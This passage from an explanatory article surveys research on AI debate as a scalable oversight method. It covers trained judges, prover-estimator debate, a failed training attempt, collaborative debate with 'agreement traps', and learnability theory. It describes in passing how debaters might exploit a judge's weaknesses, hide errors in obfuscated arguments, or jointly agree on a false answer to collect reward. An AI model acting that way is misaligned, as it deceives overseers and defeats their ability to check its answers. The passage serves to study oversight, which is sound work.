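Debate no longer had an advantage. The trained judge mostly adopted the proposer's class but gave a lower score when the visible cells contradicted it, which was enough to make the proposer name the right class most of the time. Hiding which player had revealed which cell made little difference, so the judge was hardly using the game's adversarial structure.

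This supports the idea that the critic had been compensating for exploitable weaknesses in the judge. Once training removed many of those weaknesses, the critic had fewer to compensate for. The Google DeepMind results fit this pattern, because debate's lead grew as the plain judge's policy declined. These results don't settle the matter, since a critic can also help by pointing out an error that the judge would never have found.

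The two image experiments also differed in how thoroughly the players searched. With the trained judges, the program tried only 1,296 combinations per image rather than all of them. The lone adviser sampled about 2% of the possible views, so the judge may not have faced some of the rarest tricks. In four-turn debate, the program considered only six cells at each turn. This could help explain the poor four-turn scores, because two-turn and four-turn debate had scored nearly the same with exact play against the frozen judge. The experimenters have no clear explanation for the poor scores.

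They also found that the judge's training target matters. In one design, the judge learned to predict only whether the proposer's class was right. Its training error fell steadily, but for ten of the 13 judges the proposer's accuracy ended at chance, about 10%. When most claims are wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting everything, and the proposer then gains nothing by being correct. The experimenters recommend training the judge to assign a probability to every possible answer, which is difficult for open-ended questions.

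### How far the image results carry over

Random evidence is unusually informative in this game. Most groups of four cells contain some information about the image, so an average over thousands of them is hard to beat. By contrast, random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot, so skilled players would have more to add.

The judge also lacks information more than reasoning ability. In mathematics or programming, a player can work through a difficult step and explain it, but the cells of an image contain no explanation. The experimenters let players attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal form of argument. Accuracy hardly changed, and the signals mostly repeated the proposer's claim. This result provides little evidence about ordinary language, whose words already have meanings that a judge understands.

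Training the judge also required the correct class for every image. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge fixed for this reason, warning that joint training would be a particularly bad test of debate because it assumes knowledge of the truth. The 2026 experimenters used joint training to find out why debate works and did not present it as a realistic method of oversight.

A trained judge could still be useful if it learned from questions with known answers and then judged new ones. Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments at Anthropic, which used versions of Claude 2, were a step toward this. For each question about a hidden story, a debater wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debater for persuading the judge, while the judge was trained on the correct answers.

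After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same answers without reading any arguments stayed at about 67%. The first judge had therefore learned something about reading arguments, not just become better at guessing. But the held-out questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. Radhakrishnan proposed freezing the judge and moving to a different task, which would have been closer to real oversight, but the update reports no such test.

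### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with obfuscated arguments. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next, and she can earn reward by correctly saying whether a probability is too high or too low. This continues until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge.

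Most of the checks compare Bob's probability judgments with each other. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.9. Alice breaks it into three parts that must all be true, and he gives each a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent. Together these imply a probability of only $0.8^3\approx0.51$ for the claim. If Alice has said that 0.9 was too high, her expected reward is proportional to the difference, 0.39, and Bob loses the same amount.

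In the prime-number example, Alice might offer ten ranges, one of which contains a factor that neither player can find. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Whichever range Alice picks is probably free of factors, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten more, his next error is about 0.01. Alice can no longer win by hiding an error where nobody can find it.

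Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is *stable*. The second is that an estimator with computing power comparable to any prover's can keep that prover's average reward for wrong answers low, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be mistaken before the majority changed, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, one mistake anywhere invalidates the proof, so $\rho$ is 100. The protocol rejects a correct argument if the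 prover can't find a stable way to divide it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety.

The guarantees may be hard to use in training. The estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument $d$ levels deep. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, this is $1/4096$, although the reward in a single round can be as high as 1. A learning algorithm could easily fail to detect such a small average among noisy rewards. The main theorem is also recent in its present form, because the July 2026 version redefines stability to correct an error in an early version.

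### An attempt to train the prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long stories. The two roles used separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the experiment was repeated with models of 3 and 8 billion. A stronger commercial model, in place of a human, checked the claims by majority vote. The estimator trained at every step to bring its probabilities closer to the results of those checks, while the prover trained with GRPO every fifth step.

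Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its errors remained noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and its KL divergence from the starting model was almost flat, so training had barely changed it. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 each time even though it had access to the story. The larger models made no clear progress either.

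Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that the failure is structural and not a result of scale. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy checks among the likely causes, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 steps. If a prover hardly changes, we can't tell from it where its incentives would lead a more capable learner. The study shows that this protocol is hard to train with weak models that can't yet divide a question sensibly. It did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

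Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then freezing it while the prover learns. They also suggest restricting the kinds of subclaim the prover can make.

### Players who try to agree

Other researchers question whether the players should be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models to look for the truth together. At each turn, each model identifies the central point of disagreement and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

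Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

| Source of the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaboration | 62.1% |
| The stronger adviser, without a judge | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline. Guessing between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, and accepting the stronger adviser's original answer would have worked better than either method. Collaboration's gain was 4.3 points for one pair of models and 21.3 for the other, and debate did slightly better in a test with more capable judges.

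The judge contributed little after collaboration. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the model that had been right adopted the wrong answer, the judge had almost no chance of correcting it. Jiang and colleagues call these cases *agreement traps*.

They changed only the models' instructions and trained nothing, so the study doesn't provide a new reward. They also assume that the advisers are honest. If a training run rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the models could get full reward by agreeing on something false. This would have the main weakness of consultancy, since neither model would gain by objecting.

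### Learning what the judge will accept

Most proofs about debate assume ideal players who already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its players know only that the judge belongs to a given set, and they must learn from the verdicts. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

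Lechner and colleagues first change the critic's objective. Usually a critic is trained to minimise the number of rounds it loses. They subtract the rounds it could not have won because the proposer gave a correct answer with an irrefutable argument, and call the remainder the critic's *regret*.

This matters because they look for strategies with the best worst-case guarantee. A critic might face an irrefutable argument in every round, so under the usual count every strategy has the same guarantee, and even a critic that always agrees with the proposer counts as optimal. In one small example, this lets the proposer continue with a wrong answer forever, and the players make mistakes in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. If the critic minimises regret, it always objects, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 over the whole run.

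A real critic rewarded for winning would probably still learn to object in that example. The result is about what the usual objective guarantees, not what reinforcement learning will produce.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which opponents who minimise regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating players make at most one mistake. The cooperating players all try to make as few mistakes as possible, which a training run can't reward directly without an answer key. The example therefore shows that competition can be an inefficient way to learn, but it doesn't provide a reward that would make models cooperate honestly.

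Their last results are about a judge that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. For some sets of possible judges, the players make at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is right, but $k$ wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to $k\times d$. The error rate in debate may stay well above the judge's, whereas in standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, it can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels.

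Rad and colleagues' results are more hopeful because the policy in their model can average over many verdicts whose errors follow fixed rates. Lechner and colleagues allow the wrong verdicts to fall wherever they do the most damage, and their players receive only one verdict on each new question.
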